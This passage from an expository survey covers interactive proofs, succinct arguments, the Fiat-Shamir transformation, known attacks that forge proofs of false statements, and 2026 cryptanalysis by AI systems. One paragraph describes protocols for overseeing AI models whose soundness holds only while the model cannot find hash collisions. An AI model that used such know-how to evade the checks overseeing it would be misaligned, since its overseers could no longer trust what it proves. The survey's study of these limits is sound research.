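- If the protocol is public-coin, a randomised algorithm can solve the problem with no prover at all, in time polynomial in 2^b, m^m and n.
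- If the verifier may keep coins secret, the same holds for an algorithm that can also consult a black box for NP problems.

A prover that sends few bits has few possible replies at each turn, so an algorithm can explore the tree of conversations by trying every reply at the prover's turns and sampling coins at the verifier's. If the verifier keeps its coins secret, the algorithm must sample coins that fit the conversation so far, and it does this with the black box.

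Kilian's protocol is public-coin and has four messages. Under a strong but plausible assumption about the hash function, its total communication is a power of log n. If its soundness were statistical, an algorithm could decide whether a formula is satisfiable in time 2^((log n)^c) for some constant c, far less than the exponential time most theorists think necessary.

The theorem for secret coins does not limit proofs for NP, since an algorithm with a black box for NP can already solve those problems. The 2002 paper fills this gap by showing that if the prover can establish the true claims with few bits, then there are also proofs that the false claims are false.

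- If the honest prover always succeeds, every false claim has a written refutation that a computer can check in time 2^b times a polynomial in n. Were b only about log n for all of NP, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short written proof of unsatisfiability, so NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates.
- If the honest prover sometimes fails, every false claim has an interactive proof with O(m) messages, in which the verifier's work is at most 2^b times a polynomial in m^m and n. Were b about log n and m constant for all of NP, unsatisfiability would have proofs with a constant number of rounds, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

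Goldreich and colleagues derive a similar collapse for provers that send a number of bits that is a power of log n, with slightly more than polynomial time in place of polynomial time.

Some problems still have very short proofs. In the graph protocol, the prover sends one bit per run. For suitable error probabilities, the problems with one-bit proofs are exactly those with statistical zero-knowledge proofs, in which even a verifier with unlimited computing power learns almost nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Theorists don't expect this class to contain all of NP.

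These limits are conditional and concern growth rates. They make it implausible that a general method could keep proofs very short as the claims grow. They do not settle whether a particular claim has a statistically sound proof of 58 kilobytes, because at that length 2^b far exceeds the size of any search for a certificate.

Nobody has yet proved the assumption that collision-resistant families of hash functions exist. Such a proof would also show that P and NP differ, because if they were equal, a computer could find a collision under any key in polynomial time by working it out one bit at a time.

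### Short proofs in a single message

In Kilian's protocol, the verifier must be present to send the key and the coins. A succinct non-interactive argument (SNARG) is a single short message that anyone can check later. Silvio Micali obtained the first SNARG by using a random oracle to choose the coins in Kilian's protocol. Cryptographers would prefer a SNARG whose soundness follows from an ordinary hardness assumption, as the soundness of Kilian's protocol does.

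Some setup is necessary even then, because with no message from the verifier, a program could have a forged proof built in, just as Rogaway's program has a collision built in. Most SNARGs therefore use a common reference string, a public string that a trusted party or a public source of randomness supplies before the prover begins.

*Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions* (Gentry and Wichs, 2010) proves that no black-box reduction can base the soundness of a SNARG for NP on a falsifiable assumption, unless the assumption is false. Soundness is usually proved by a black-box reduction, which runs the cheating prover without using any knowledge of how it works. An assumption is falsifiable if it amounts to a game between an attacker and an efficient challenger that can tell whether the attacker has won. For "factoring is hard", the challenger multiplies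 two random primes, and the attacker wins by finding them from the product. Nearly all the common assumptions in cryptography are falsifiable, including collision resistance and the assumptions behind RSA and lattice-based encryption.

The theorem concerns adaptive soundness, in which the prover may choose its claim after seeing the reference string. It requires NP to contain true and false claims that are very hard to tell apart. The proof compares two provers.

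One prover has unlimited power, and it picks a false claim and searches for a forged proof. The other is an ordinary program that picks a true claim and its certificate, then proves the claim honestly. Because the proofs are short, the unlimited prover can choose its forgeries so that no efficient program can distinguish its output from the ordinary prover's.

Any black-box reduction must win the challenger's game when it has access to the unlimited prover. It must then win about as often with the ordinary prover, because otherwise the challenger's verdict would be an efficient way to tell the two provers apart. But the reduction and the ordinary prover together form an efficient attacker that wins the game without any help from a cheating prover, so the assumption was already false.

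In Kilian's protocol, the reduction avoids this problem by rewinding the prover to the same root and sending new coins. Only a cheating prover will then give contradictory answers. This method does not work on a prover that sends a single message, because it receives no later challenge that it could answer differently.

The barrier still applies when only a verifier with a secret key can check the proofs, or when the proofs are only slightly shorter than the claim and its certificate. It leaves several ways to build SNARGs and doesn't show that they are unsound.

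Many SNARGs for NP rely on a random oracle or on a stronger assumption, such as a knowledge assumption. A knowledge assumption states that if a program can produce a certain kind of output, a related secret can be extracted from it. No challenger can efficiently test whether this is true of a given program, so such assumptions are not falsifiable.

SNARGs can be based on standard assumptions if they cover fewer kinds of claims. Some cover deterministic polynomial-time computations, and others check a large batch of NP claims with a proof about as long as the certificate for a single claim. The proof of Gentry and Wichs does not apply to claims in P, because it relies on true and false claims that are hard to tell apart, and anyone can check a claim in P by redoing the computation.

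A non-adaptive SNARG has weaker soundness because the bound covers only false claims that the prover chose before seeing the reference string. *Universal SNARGs for NP from Proofs of Correctness* (Jin, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) constructs one for all of NP from a batch argument of the kind just mentioned and encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. The scheme is universal because it is sound if any SNARG of comparable size exists whose correctness has a short formal proof, even if the scheme's designer doesn't know what that SNARG is. The paper also gives constructions with adaptive soundness.

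A slower reduction, with enough time to tell true claims from false ones, isn't fooled by the ordinary prover. But using one requires the stronger assumption that the underlying problem is hard even for attackers with that much time.

The non-adaptive route is also limited. *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS* (Chen and Jin, 2026) considers schemes whose reference string is much shorter than the certificate. Assuming pseudorandom generators that withstand even tests that can guess, it rules out black-box reductions to falsifiable assumptions if the reduction fixes all its questions in advance and runs the cheating prover only a limited number of times, independent of the size of the claim. For SNARGs whose proofs can be updated as a computation continues, it rules out a wider range of reductions under a standard lattice assumption. All known SNARGs based on the ordinary, polynomial-time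 hardness of standard problems have reductions that run the prover only once, so a scheme for NP with a short reference string would need a new kind of soundness proof.

### Short, general or free of assumptions

A designer would like short proofs, coverage of all of NP, and soundness against every prover, but the theorems of Goldreich and colleagues suggest that no system can have all three.

| Protocol | What the prover sends | Claims it covers | What soundness assumes about the prover |
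|---|---|---|---|
| Written certificate | The whole certificate | NP | Nothing |
| Graph protocol | One bit per run | Two graphs are not isomorphic | Nothing about its computing power |
| Circuit protocol | An amount that grows with the number of layers | Circuits with few layers and regular wiring | Nothing about its computing power |
| Kilian's protocol | A root and a few openings | NP | It can't find collisions |
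| SNARG | One short message | NP | More than a black-box reduction to a falsifiable assumption can support, if soundness is adaptive |

Chen and colleagues give two kinds of protocol for overseeing AI models, one statistically sound and the other computationally sound. Suppose a computation has 1,000 layers and consults a human expert in 10 successive stages. Leaving out logarithmic factors and some security parameters, the statistically sound kind takes on the order of 10,000 rounds. The computationally sound kind takes a constant number of rounds, and its verifier consults the expert about a tenth as often. But the prover commits to its record of the expert's answers with a hash tree, so the protocol is sound only as long as the model can't find hash collisions.

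## Removing the interaction by hashing, and how that can fail

Kilian's protocol needs a verifier who is present to send random challenges. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to do without one. The prover computes each challenge itself, by applying a hash function H to the claim and everything it has sent so far. For a claim x and prover messages m₁, m₂, …, the challenges are

r₁ = H(x, m₁), r₂ = H(x, m₁, m₂), and so on.

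In the Fiat-Shamir transformation, the prover publishes its messages, and anyone can recompute the challenges by hashing and run the verifier's checks. This works only for public-coin protocols. In the graph protocol, for instance, the prover would learn the verifier's secret coin.

The hash function now enforces the order of messages and challenges. If the prover changes m₁, it gets a different r₁, which it should be unable to predict, so it still has to fix each message before it learns the next challenge. The hash input must also include the claim, because otherwise a prover could compute the challenges first and then choose a false claim to fit them.

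Fiat and Shamir designed their method for digital signatures, but it is now used much more widely. Arnon and Yogev (2025) write in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* that nearly all SNARK-based systems depend on it, and Orrù (2026) drafts a common specification for it in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*.

### Micali's proofs

Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) uses hashing to remove the interaction from Kilian's protocol. The claim to be proved is that a machine M, given input x, outputs y after t steps. The prover runs M, records every step, and writes the record as a PCP. It then follows Kilian's protocol, except that it hashes the claim and the root to get the coins for k runs of the PCP test, and publishes the root and the openings together as one message.

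The honest prover's work is polynomial in t, and the verifier's grows only as a power of log t. M can be any machine, so the method isn't limited to NP.

Convincing proofs of false claims may exist in these systems, which Micali calls "deliberately inconsistent". The reader accepts a proof because they believe that the process that produced it had too little computing power to find a forgery. A limited prover can then establish more than an unlimited one, because the verifier can accept weaker evidence from a source that could not have faked it. With a suitable k, Micali's verifier can check any claim in EXP, whereas an interactive proof with one prover can establish only claims in PSPACE. Micali considers the limit on the prover harmless in practice because no prover in our universe could carry out 2^1,000 steps, but a prover that found a shortcut might not need that many.

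### Private retries

Micali's soundness proof treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function whose outputs are independent random values that everyone can query. Chiesa and Yogev, in *Tight Security Bounds for Micali's SNARGs*, give the standard bound. A prover that makes at most t queries gets a false claim accepted with probability at most

t · ε + 4t²/2^λ,

where ε is the error of the PCP test and λ is the number of bits in each output. The second term covers attacks on the tree, such as collisions. The first is the price of removing the verifier. A prover whose text fails the test can change one symbol, which gives a new root and new coins, and try again.

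The bound limits only the number of queries. The prover can compute for as long as it likes between queries, but this doesn't help because a random oracle has no pattern to discover. A quantum prover can query many inputs at once, in superposition. For three-message protocols, *Security of the Fiat-Shamir Transformation in the Quantum Random-Oracle Model* (2019) shows that this weakens the security bound by at most a polynomial factor.

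Suppose a false claim passes a single attempt with probability 2^−40. A live verifier sees each of a cheating prover's failed attempts. Even if the verifier allowed a million attempts, the chance that any of them succeeded would be below one in a million.

When the prover gets the coins from a hash, it can discard failed attempts without anyone seeing them. If the PCP has 2^30 symbols, the prover can make a new attempt by changing one symbol, recomputing the 31 hashes up to the root, and hashing once more to get new coins. Making 2^40 attempts therefore takes 2^45 hashes, or about ten hours at a billion hashes per second. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2^-40, the prover has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in that time.

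To keep the total error at 2^−40 against a prover that makes 2^80 queries, the designer can limit each term of the bound to 2^−41. The PCP test then needs an error of 2^−121, which takes 121 repetitions of a test with error 1/2, compared with about 40 in the live protocol. The hash output needs to be 203 bits long.

Chiesa and Yogev lower the second figure to 166 bits by labelling every hash input with its place in the tree. Without these labels, a prover that finds one collision between a leaf containing 0 and a leaf containing 1 can reuse it at every position and give whichever answer it likes. The labels limit one collision to a choice between two texts, which at most doubles the prover's chance. For 2^128 queries and an error of 2^−128, their analysis shrinks an illustrative proof from 675 to 496 kilobytes.

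Hashing makes statistically sound protocols vulnerable to a prover with enough computing power in the same way. Against a live verifier, the sum-check prover that claims 13 instead of 12 escapes detection in the first round with probability 3/|F|. After hashing, it can try different first messages, each agreeing with the honest one at a different set of three points, until one succeeds. In the field with 2^61 − 1 elements, this takes about 7.7 × 10^17 attempts on average, which ten thousand computers at a billion hashes per second can make within a day. In the field with 2^127 − 1 elements, the same computers would need around 10^17 years.

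Hashing can also undo the security gained by repetition. In the argument of Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, a cheating prover can prepare for heads or for tails but not both, so forty successive rounds give an error of 2^−40. If the prover hashes after every round to get the next coin, it can redo each round until the coin suits it before moving on. Each round takes two tries on average, so the whole forgery takes about eighty. To prevent this, the designer has to make the prover commit to all forty rounds first and take all forty coins from a single hash. For inherently sequential protocols, the transformation requires a stronger property called round-by-round soundness, which roughly means that a false claim has only a tiny chance of turning into a true one in each round. Sum-check over a large field has this property.

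### A hash function is also a program

All these numbers depend on assuming a random oracle, and no such thing exists. A real hash function is a short public program, which a prover can study, rewrite or build into other programs. Kim's machine-checked theorem about the circuit protocol does not cover hashing, since Kim assumes that the challenges are uniformly random.

In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, first presented in 1998, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (2001) asked what properties a real function would need to replace the random oracle. At the least, it should be infeasible to find an input that stands in some rare relation to its own output, a property they call correlation intractability. The Fiat-Shamir transformation seems to need exactly this property. Its input is the conversation so far, and the rare outputs are the challenges that would allow a false claim to be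 accepted.

No family of functions has this property for every rare relation. Let s be the string that describes a function f_s, and consider the relation that pairs each s with f_s(s). Given s, a random oracle returns f_s(s) with negligible probability. But anyone who uses f_s in place of the oracle knows s and can compute f_s(s), which gives a pair in the relation.

Canetti and colleagues turned this into a signature scheme that is secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. The signer reveals its secret key if the message describes a function whose output on that message equals the oracle's. With a random oracle, this practically never happens. With a real hash function, an attacker can get the key by submitting the function's own description. Checking such messages could take the signer too long, so in the final version the attacker attaches one of Micali's proofs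 that the outputs match.

Nobody would design such a scheme except to make this point. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed so much about its implications that they wrote separate conclusions. Canetti called the random oracle a bad abstraction for analysing security. Goldreich said it could serve as a sanity check that rules out some insecure designs without proving anything about the rest. Halevi still preferred standards based on schemes with a security proof in the random oracle model to standards based on schemes without one.

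Later counterexamples applied more directly to Fiat-Shamir. Arnon and Yogev illustrate the idea behind them with a toy protocol inspired by Boaz Barak's 2001 protocol. The prover commits to an input for a program fixed beforehand, and the verifier replies with a random string. The prover wins if its claim is true or if the program, run on the committed input, outputs the verifier's string. With a live verifier, the prover could meet the second condition only by guessing the string. Hashing replaces the random string with the output of a known function, which the program can compute. In 2003 Goldwasser and Kalai proved in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* that Fiat-Shamir turns some secure three-message identification schemes into insecure signature schemes, whatever hash function the designer picks.

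### A circuit that computes its own challenge

For two decades defenders could say that every broken protocol had been built to break. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, attacked one that people had designed to work: a succinct argument based on the circuit protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, of a kind in practical use. The prover commits to a private input w, and the verifier holds a digest of the circuit, a short string computed from its description. The prover claims that some w makes the circuit output a certain list y. To check this, the verifier compares the polynomial extension of the claimed output with that of the real output at a challenge point r. After hashing,

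r = H(digest, y, commitment to w).

The attackers' circuit does the following with its input w.

1. It treats w as the digest of a circuit and computes the commitment to w.
2. It computes γ = H(w, (0, 0), commitment to w).
3. It outputs the pair (γ, γ − 1).

The two outputs always differ by one, so the claim "some w gives the output (0, 0)" is false. The prover uses the circuit's own digest as w, which makes the number γ inside the circuit equal to the verifier's challenge r. The extension of the real output is γ − X, which is 0 at X = γ, and the extension of (0, 0) is 0 everywhere. For example, if γ is 5, the real output is (5, 4), its extension is 5 − X, and the verifier tests it at X = 5. The two extensions agree at the point the verifier tests, so the claim about the next layer is true and the prover follows the protocol honestly from there. The forgery always works, whatever the hash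 function, because the circuit and the prover only have to compute the function, not break it.

The construction takes the digest as an input to avoid circularity. Building a prediction of r into the circuit would change the circuit, and therefore the digest and r.

A second version starts with any circuit C and any output y* that the prover wants to pass off as real. It builds a new circuit that computes the same function as C, but for which the prover can still "prove" the output y*. The new circuit contains a switch that chooses between the real output and y*, and the switch always picks the real one. The prover pretends that the switch is in the other position, and the circuit is designed so that the next challenge fails to expose this. Testing the circuit on every input would reveal nothing wrong, so any security guarantee would have to depend on how the circuit is written and not only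 on what it computes.

### Replies and repairs

Both versions require someone to choose a malicious circuit. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the situation "highly contrived" and expects no practical attack to come of it. That is fair when the verifier's side wrote the circuit and kept it simple, but much less reassuring when the prover supplies the program, or when the circuit can run any program it receives, as a zkVM does. Khovratovich and colleagues sketch an attack on such general-purpose circuits in which the prover passes in the attacking program as part of the input, so leaving the hash function out of the circuit is no defence. They also give versions whose circuit doesn't depend on a specific hash function, though these require either a very deep circuit or further assumptions. Cryptography Engineering's *how to prove false statements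 part 2* (2025) concludes more harshly that idealised models can inspire confidence in completely insecure schemes.

One countermeasure is to ensure that the circuit can't compute the hash function, for example by making the function deeper than any circuit the system accepts. Khovratovich and colleagues suggest this but leave open whether it is secure. Arnon and Yogev consider it highly impractical, since hash functions are simple by design and proof systems are meant to check large computations.

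Their own repair requires the prover to solve a puzzle before it can get the challenge. The prover hashes the claim and its first message to get the puzzle, solves it, and then hashes everything along with the solution to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle must take more work than the circuit can do, while checking the solution is quick. The circuit can't receive the solution as part of its input either, because the puzzle depends on the commitment to that input.

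Arnon and Yogev prove that this works in a model where the circuit, too, can query the random oracle. The ordinary transformation fails in that model, so the model captures the known attacks. The proof covers only three-message protocols so far, and it might not rule out an attack that exploits the inner workings of a particular hash function.

### Hash functions with a soundness proof

The impossibility result of Canetti and colleagues has a loophole. It concerns functions that must cope with every rare relation, including relations more complex than the function itself, whereas a particular protocol needs protection only from its own bad challenges. The paper reports a construction by Kobbi Nissim for a relation known in advance. Suppose a program can recognise the bad challenges for each message, and they never make up more than half of all challenges. The key of the hash function is a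 list of random values s₁, …, s_n, and H(x) is the first value on the list that is not bad for x. All n values are bad for a given x with probability at most 2^−n. If messages have m bits, the chance that any message at all has a bad hash is at most

2^m · 2^−n = 2^(m−n).

With a list 40 entries longer than the message, that probability is 2^−40, and no amount of computing power helps the prover because there is nothing for it to find.

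However, whoever computes H must be able to recognise bad challenges. In sum-check, this requires knowing the honest polynomial, and a verifier who knew that would hardly need a prover. In other protocols, it requires a secret that the prover must not learn, such as a key that opens the prover's commitments.

Lattice cryptography avoids the problem of secrets. In 2019 Chris Peikert and Sina Shiehian built suitable hash functions from learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. The key of such a function hides a program, which in normal use is a dummy. The soundness proof replaces the dummy with a program that computes the bad challenge for each message, with the hash set up so that it never equals that challenge. A prover that often hit bad challenges under the normal key would stop doing so under the replacement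 key. Its behaviour would therefore reveal which program the key hides, which would amount to solving LWE.

This argument works only if each message has few bad challenges, which statistical soundness ensures. Kilian's protocol doesn't meet this condition. Valid openings exist for almost every root and every challenge, so every challenge is bad. Arnon and Yogev cite 2019 work by James Bartusek and colleagues showing that the hashed form of such protocols can be insecure.

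Choudhuri, Jain and Jin, in *Non-Interactive Batch Arguments for NP from Standard Assumptions*, keep proofs short while still using hash functions of this kind. Their protocol checks many NP claims at once, and its key has two modes. In one mode, the protocol is statistically sound for a single claim in the batch, chosen by the designer. The prover can't tell which mode the key is in or which claim was chosen. If some claim in the batch is false, the soundness proof can set the key for that claim and then apply the argument about bad challenges.

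A long computation can be treated as such a batch by making one small claim per step, namely that the machine's state at that step leads to the next state. Hashes of the states link the steps. *SNARGs for P from LWE* (Choudhuri, Jain and Jin, 2021) used this approach to construct the first one-message arguments for all deterministic polynomial-time computations from standard assumptions. For T steps, the proof, the reference string and the verifier's time all grow only as a power of log T. Earlier constructions from standard assumptions handled only computations of limited depth and needed LWE to withstand much longer attacks. The guarantee does not cover a prover that can solve LWE.

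*Rate-1 Non-Interactive Arguments for Batch-NP and Applications* (Devadas, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) made the batch proofs shorter. When each claim has a certificate of m bits, the proof has m bits plus an overhead that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of claims. Earlier proofs multiplied m by such a factor. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) deals with computations that consult an outside source. The source signs its answers, so a prover has to forge a signature to substitute a false one.

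Arnon and Yogev note that hash functions with soundness proofs of this kind still have limited practical use and often lack concrete efficiency. Deployed systems use ordinary hash functions such as SHA-256 and BLAKE2, on the unproven assumption that what holds for a random oracle also holds for these functions.

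## Ways a prover can exceed the soundness assumptions

The soundness theorem of an argument covers provers that run for at most t steps and can't solve a certain problem in that time. A prover can fall outside the theorem if it has more time, a quantum computer or a better algorithm. It may also have started work on a fixed public parameter years before the protocol began, or know a trapdoor, which is a secret that makes forging easy. Which of these advantages matters depends on the protocol. None of them helps a single prover against a statistically sound protocol, provided that the protocol's assumptions about the verifier's coins, the order of messages and the verifier's code hold.

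### More computing time

Designers can plan for a prover's extra speed more easily than for its other advantages. If a hash function with 256-bit outputs behaves like a random function, each pair of outputs matches with probability 2^−256. A prover that computes t outputs has about t²/2 pairs, so its chance of finding a collision is about t²/2^257 until t gets close to 2^128.

A prover that computes 10^21 hashes a second, roughly the rate of the whole Bitcoin network, finds a collision within a year with probability about 4 × 10^−21. It would need about 11 billion years to compute 2^128 hashes. A prover a thousand times as fast has a million times the chance of finding a collision in a year, which is still only 4 × 10^−15. A loose reduction uses up part of this margin, as in the example of Kilian's protocol, where the collision finder took 2^134 steps.

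Many SNARKs rely on elliptic curves instead of hash functions. The points of such a curve form a group, in which any two points can be added. The discrete logarithm problem is to find how many copies of one point add up to another. Pollard's rho, a general method for solving it, takes about 2^128 operations on the widely used curve P-256 and 2^192 on P-384, according to ecdlp.live's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?*

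### Quantum computation

Larger parameters do little to protect elliptic curves against a quantum computer, because the quantum algorithm Peter Shor found in 1994 computes discrete logarithms and factors numbers in polynomial time. Google researchers estimate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough to break a 256-bit curve in minutes (Basis Desk, *Google Cuts Quantum Attack Threshold for Crypto Keys*, 2026), but no machine capable of this exists yet.

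Hash functions lose much less security to a quantum prover. Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp showed in 1997 that a quantum computer can find a collision in a λ-bit hash function with about 2^(λ/3) queries, and later work proved that finding one in a random function requires about that many. For a 256-bit hash, this is about 2^85 queries instead of the 2^128 a classical computer needs. But the algorithm also needs about 2^85 stored values that it can look up in superposition. A 2017 version without such a memory takes about 2^102 steps. A designer who wants finding a collision to require about 2^128 quantum queries can use 384-bit outputs.

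A quantum prover also gains when it searches privately for a lucky challenge after the Fiat-Shamir transformation. For Micali's proofs, Alessandro Chiesa, Peter Manohar and Nicholas Spooner showed in 2019 that the bound t · ε + 4t²/2^λ becomes, up to constant factors,

t² · ε + t³/2^λ.

Keeping the argument's error at 2^−40 against a quantum prover that makes 2^80 queries requires a PCP test with an error of about 2^−201 and about 281 bits of hash output. For a classical prover making the same number of queries, the figures are about 2^−121 and 203 bits.

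### Rewinding a quantum prover

A quantum prover can also invalidate a soundness proof without solving the hard problem. The reduction for Kilian's protocol has to rewind the prover many times, but reading a quantum prover's answer can change its state, and nobody can copy an unknown quantum state.

A quantum prover might hold a state that lets it open a Merkle root to suit any one challenge, but only once, because reading the answer destroys the state. It could convince the verifier of a false claim every time, yet nobody could extract a collision from it because it would never hold two conflicting openings. Andris Ambainis, Ansis Rosmanis and Dominique Unruh showed in 2014 that, given a suitable black box, such provers exist for commitments that meet the ordinary definition of security.

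Chiesa, Ma, Spooner and Zhandry repaired the proof for Kilian's protocol in 2021. Their proof requires the hash function to be collapsing, a property Unruh had introduced. Suppose a quantum computer holds a superposition of many messages with the same hash. Measuring the message leaves just one of them. The function is collapsing if no efficient quantum algorithm can tell whether this measurement took place. Random oracles and certain hash functions based on LWE have this property.

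The new reduction works as follows.

1. It estimates p, the prover's probability of success over the verifier's coins, using a measurement designed so that a second estimate would give nearly the same value.
2. It sends random coins. If the prover's answer passes the checks, the reduction reads and records it.
3. Reading the answer may have lowered the probability of success. The reduction therefore alternates between two measurements until the state again succeeds with probability close to p.
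4. It goes back to step 2 with new coins.

The repair in step 3 is designed for a measurement with two outcomes, such as "accept" and "reject", but a full answer has far more possible outcomes. Because the hash function is collapsing, an efficient repair procedure can't detect any difference between measuring the full answer and measuring only the verdict, so it succeeds about as often in both cases. The repaired state may differ from the original, as long as it is about as likely to convince the verifier. The reduction can then collect enough openings to assemble the text of the PCP.

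A designer who replaces elliptic curves with a problem that resists quantum computers still has to check the soundness proof. If the proof rewinds the prover and nobody has adapted it for quantum provers, it gives no guarantee against them.

### A better algorithm

Finding a collision in a 256-bit hash function takes about 2^128 steps only if the function has no exploitable pattern. Two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, turned out to have one. MD5 has 128-bit outputs, so finding a collision should take about 2^64 steps, but cryptographers published one in 2004 and an ordinary laptop can now find one within seconds. SHA-1 has 160-bit outputs, so a collision should take about 2^80 steps, but the first public one, in 2017, took about 2^63, roughly 100,000 times fewer.

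Attacks can also improve gradually. Many SNARKs use a curve called BN254, which its designers expected to provide 128 bits of security. In 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a better algorithm for discrete logarithms in the fields that such curves depend on, and estimates for BN254 fell to about 100 bits. The soundness theorems of those SNARKs remained correct, but a prover needed hundreds of millions of times less work to break the assumption behind them.

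Many newer systems use hash functions such as Poseidon, which can be expressed with few equations in a circuit. Cryptographers have studied these functions for far less time than SHA-256, so there is less evidence that no shortcut exists for breaking them.

### Precomputation and trapdoors

The time bound t in a soundness theorem has to include all the work the prover has done since the public parameters became known. In 2015, after a week of computation on one 512-bit prime, David Adrian and colleagues could find any discrete logarithm modulo that prime in about a minute. If a verifier reuses a prime, giving the prover an hour to answer therefore doesn't limit the prover to an hour of work.

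Precomputation helps less on a 256-bit curve. A general method that Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2013 can build a table of 2^85 entries in about 2^171 steps, after which each logarithm takes about 2^85 steps. A single logarithm takes 2^128 steps without the table, so building it saves work only for someone who wants trillions of logarithms. Fixed hash functions are more vulnerable to precomputation, because a collision stays useful for as long as anyone uses the function. Kilian's protocol avoids this by using a fresh hash key for each run.

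With a trapdoor, the prover needs hardly any computation. Many pairing-based SNARKs use a commitment to polynomials that Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg published in 2010. The setup picks a secret number τ, publishes 1, τ, τ² and further powers in encoded form, as points on a curve, and then destroys τ. The commitment to a polynomial f is the encoded value of f(τ). To prove that f(z) = y, the prover sends the encoded value of

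q(τ) = (f(τ) − y)/(τ − z).

The verifier uses a pairing, an operation that can check a multiplication of encoded values, to confirm that q(τ)(τ − z) = f(τ) − y. If f(z) = y, then X − z divides f(X) − y without remainder, so the quotient q is a polynomial and the prover can build the encoded value of q(τ) from the published powers. If f(z) ≠ y, q is not a polynomial and the prover can't build the encoded value this way.

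Anyone who knows τ can forge a proof by division. For example, if f(X) = X² + 1 and τ = 5, then modulo 101, f(τ) = 26 and f(2) = 5. To prove the false claim that f(2) = 7, a forger computes (26 − 7)/(5 − 2) = 19/3, which is 40 because 3 × 40 = 120 leaves the remainder 19. The verifier's check accepts the proof computed from this value.

To keep τ secret, organisers let many people contribute to it in turn. Nobody can reconstruct τ if even one contributor destroys their share, and Ethereum's setup in 2023 had more than 140,000 contributions. This doesn't protect against a prover that can compute discrete logarithms, because it can work out τ from the published powers. It then has the trapdoor to every system that shares the setup.

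### Conjectures about codes

STARKs and other hash-based arguments have no such trapdoor. But many of them keep their proofs short by relying on a conjecture about error-correcting codes, which is separate from the assumption about the hash function.

In these systems, the prover uses a Merkle tree to commit to a table that should contain the values of a low-degree polynomial at n points. The rate ρ is the number of coefficients divided by n. If the table differs from every such polynomial in at least a fraction δ of its entries, each random query misses the differences with probability at most 1 − δ. To avoid testing many tables separately, the verifier asks for a random combination of them and tests that. This is safe only if tables that are far from low-degree polynomials rarely combine into one that is close. Results that prove this are called proximity gaps.

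In 2020 Eli Ben-Sasson, Dan Carmon, Yuval Ishai, Swastik Kopparty and Shubhangi Saraf proved a proximity gap for δ up to 1 − √ρ, and conjectured one for δ almost up to 1 − ρ. At rate 1/4, under the proved result, a bad table can pass each query with probability about 1/2, so an error of 2^−128 takes 128 queries. The conjecture lowers that probability to about 1/4, so 64 queries are enough. Each query adds a Merkle tree path to the proof, so relying on the conjecture makes the proof shorter. With 64 queries, however, the proved error for this step is about 2^−64.

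In November 2025 Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart, and separately Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen, refuted the strongest versions of the conjecture, which allow δ up to 1 − ρ. Crites and Stewart proposed a replacement with a slightly lower limit on δ that depends on the size of the field. For a field with 2^128 elements and rate 1/4, the limit falls from 0.75 to about 0.744, and 64 queries give about 126 bits instead of 128.

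The loss is small if the replacement is true. The same month, Ben-Sasson, Carmon, Kopparty, Saraf and Ulrich Haböck improved the proved bounds below 1 − √ρ. Rohan Goyal and Venkatesan Guruswami proved proximity gaps almost up to 1 − ρ for codes whose n points are chosen at random. Deployed systems use regularly spaced points, which make the prover much faster. For those codes, this work left open what happens between 1 − √ρ and the new limit, where designers had set many of their parameters. The counterexamples are special tables, not forged proofs, but a stronger prover would be better at finding tables that do make a forgery possible.

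### What AI systems found in 2026

During 2026, AI systems became a major source of new attacks. In July, an AI system produced a key-recovery attack on HAWK-256, a small version of a lattice-based signature scheme that the designers had published as a challenge. The versions meant for use have larger lattices, and proof systems generally don't rely on the hardness of the problem behind HAWK. A forged signature can still undermine an argument when the claim is about signed data, such as answers signed by an outside source.

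Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents propose large numbers of attacks and kept only those that survived exact tests. These attacks showed that eight published constructions fail at their stated parameters or do not meet their stated claims. One was a lattice-based commitment that can be opened to any message with certainty. An argument that relied on it would have no binding commitment, even though the underlying lattice problem is as hard as before. All eight faults were in the constructions, not the assumptions, so a table of hard problems and their best attacks would not have revealed them.

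In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published algorithms, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model, that disproved two long-standing hypotheses about ordinary computation. The first hypothesis was that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps, and the second was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points takes about n³. The new algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the first improvement saves less than 2% of the work, ignoring constant factors. Deployed arguments don't depend on either problem, but many researchers had tried to beat these bounds for decades, and their failure had seemed good evidence that nobody could.

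The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). OpenAI announced on October 26 that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, so it saves no work on any formula a computer could store.

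Within weeks, researchers applied the method to cryptographic problems.

- Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)*, used it to factor a number N without randomness in N^o(1) steps, where the previous record was N^(1/5+o(1)). The methods that people actually use to factor large numbers don't have to meet this standard and were already faster.
- A group in Bochum published a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, as kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*.
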